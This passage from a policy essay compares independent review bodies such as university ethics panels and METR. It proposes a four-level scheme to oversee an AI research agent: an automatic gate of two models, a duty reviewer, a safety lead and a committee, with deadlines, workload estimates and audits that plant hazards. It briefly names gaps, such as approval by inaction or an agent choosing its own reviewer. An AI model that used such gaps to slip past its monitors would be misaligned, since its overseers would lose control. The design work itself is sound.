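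A university's IRE and METR are independent in different ways. The IRE's members aren't allowed to have a conflict of interest with the project they review, but the university sets up the panel and benefits from the grant. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, and METR can criticise the company in public. However, federal policy requires the IRE to exist, and a university that abolished it could lose funding, while METR has no such protection. The funding agency makes the final decision after an IRE review, and Anthropic makes it after a METR review.

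The best arrangement would combine METR's freedom to publish with the IRE's legal mandate. Examiners would also need to know the relevant science. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR specialises in AI models, so screening a laboratory that works with pathogens would require biologists too.

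### A proposal with four levels

The following arrangement is a proposal, and its time limits are only reasonable starting points. It sends each research idea to the lowest level that can judge it and names someone who must decide:

| Level | What goes there | Named decider | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic gate | Every proposal and tool call | An engineer who answers for the settings of two models from different developers and a list of fixed limits | One minute |
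| 2. Duty reviewer | Anything that either model or the list flags | The person on duty, who doesn't work on the project | One working day |
| 3. Safety lead | Possible serious harm, a change in research aims, or a new version of a rejected idea | The laboratory's safety lead, who can change or stop any project | Five working days |
| 4. Committee | Potential DGOF research, or comparable dangers in other fields | The chair of the IRE or an equivalent panel, after hearing its members | 30 days |

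AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. Here, the automatic gate would do both by blocking a doubtful idea and sending it to the duty reviewer. The agent could continue with ideas that had already passed.

If a decider missed the deadline, the idea would stay blocked and go to a named deputy. Automatic approval would be more convenient, but an overworked reviewer could then let a dangerous project through by doing nothing. The agent must not be able to choose which level reviews its work. Federally funded projects with DGOF potential would still need the separate federal review, which may take another 90 days.

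The workload looks manageable. With 10,000 proposals a month, two models that each wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones would produce about 405 flags, if their false alarms were unrelated. A 20-minute first look at each flag would take 135 hours. If the duty reviewer sent a fifth of them to the safety lead, who spent two hours on each, that would add 162 hours. If a five-member committee reviewed five cases a month, and each member spent two hours on each case, that would add 50 hours. The total is about 347 hours, slightly more than two full-time jobs. A two-hour review of every flag would take 810 hours.

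An outside examiner would audit a random sample of cases from all four levels every three months, including approved ideas, and publish how many planted hazards the laboratory had missed. It would not decide individual cases. Its contract should run for a fixed period that the laboratory can't cut short.

A university with a single agent could assign one person to both the second and third levels, as long as she wasn't the PI of the project under review. The PI would keep her existing duty to halt dangerous work at any time. Following Tang and colleagues' order of priorities, a new laboratory could start by sending every physical experiment to the safety lead. It could then let routine ones through at the first level once the examiner's results showed the automatic gate was reliable.
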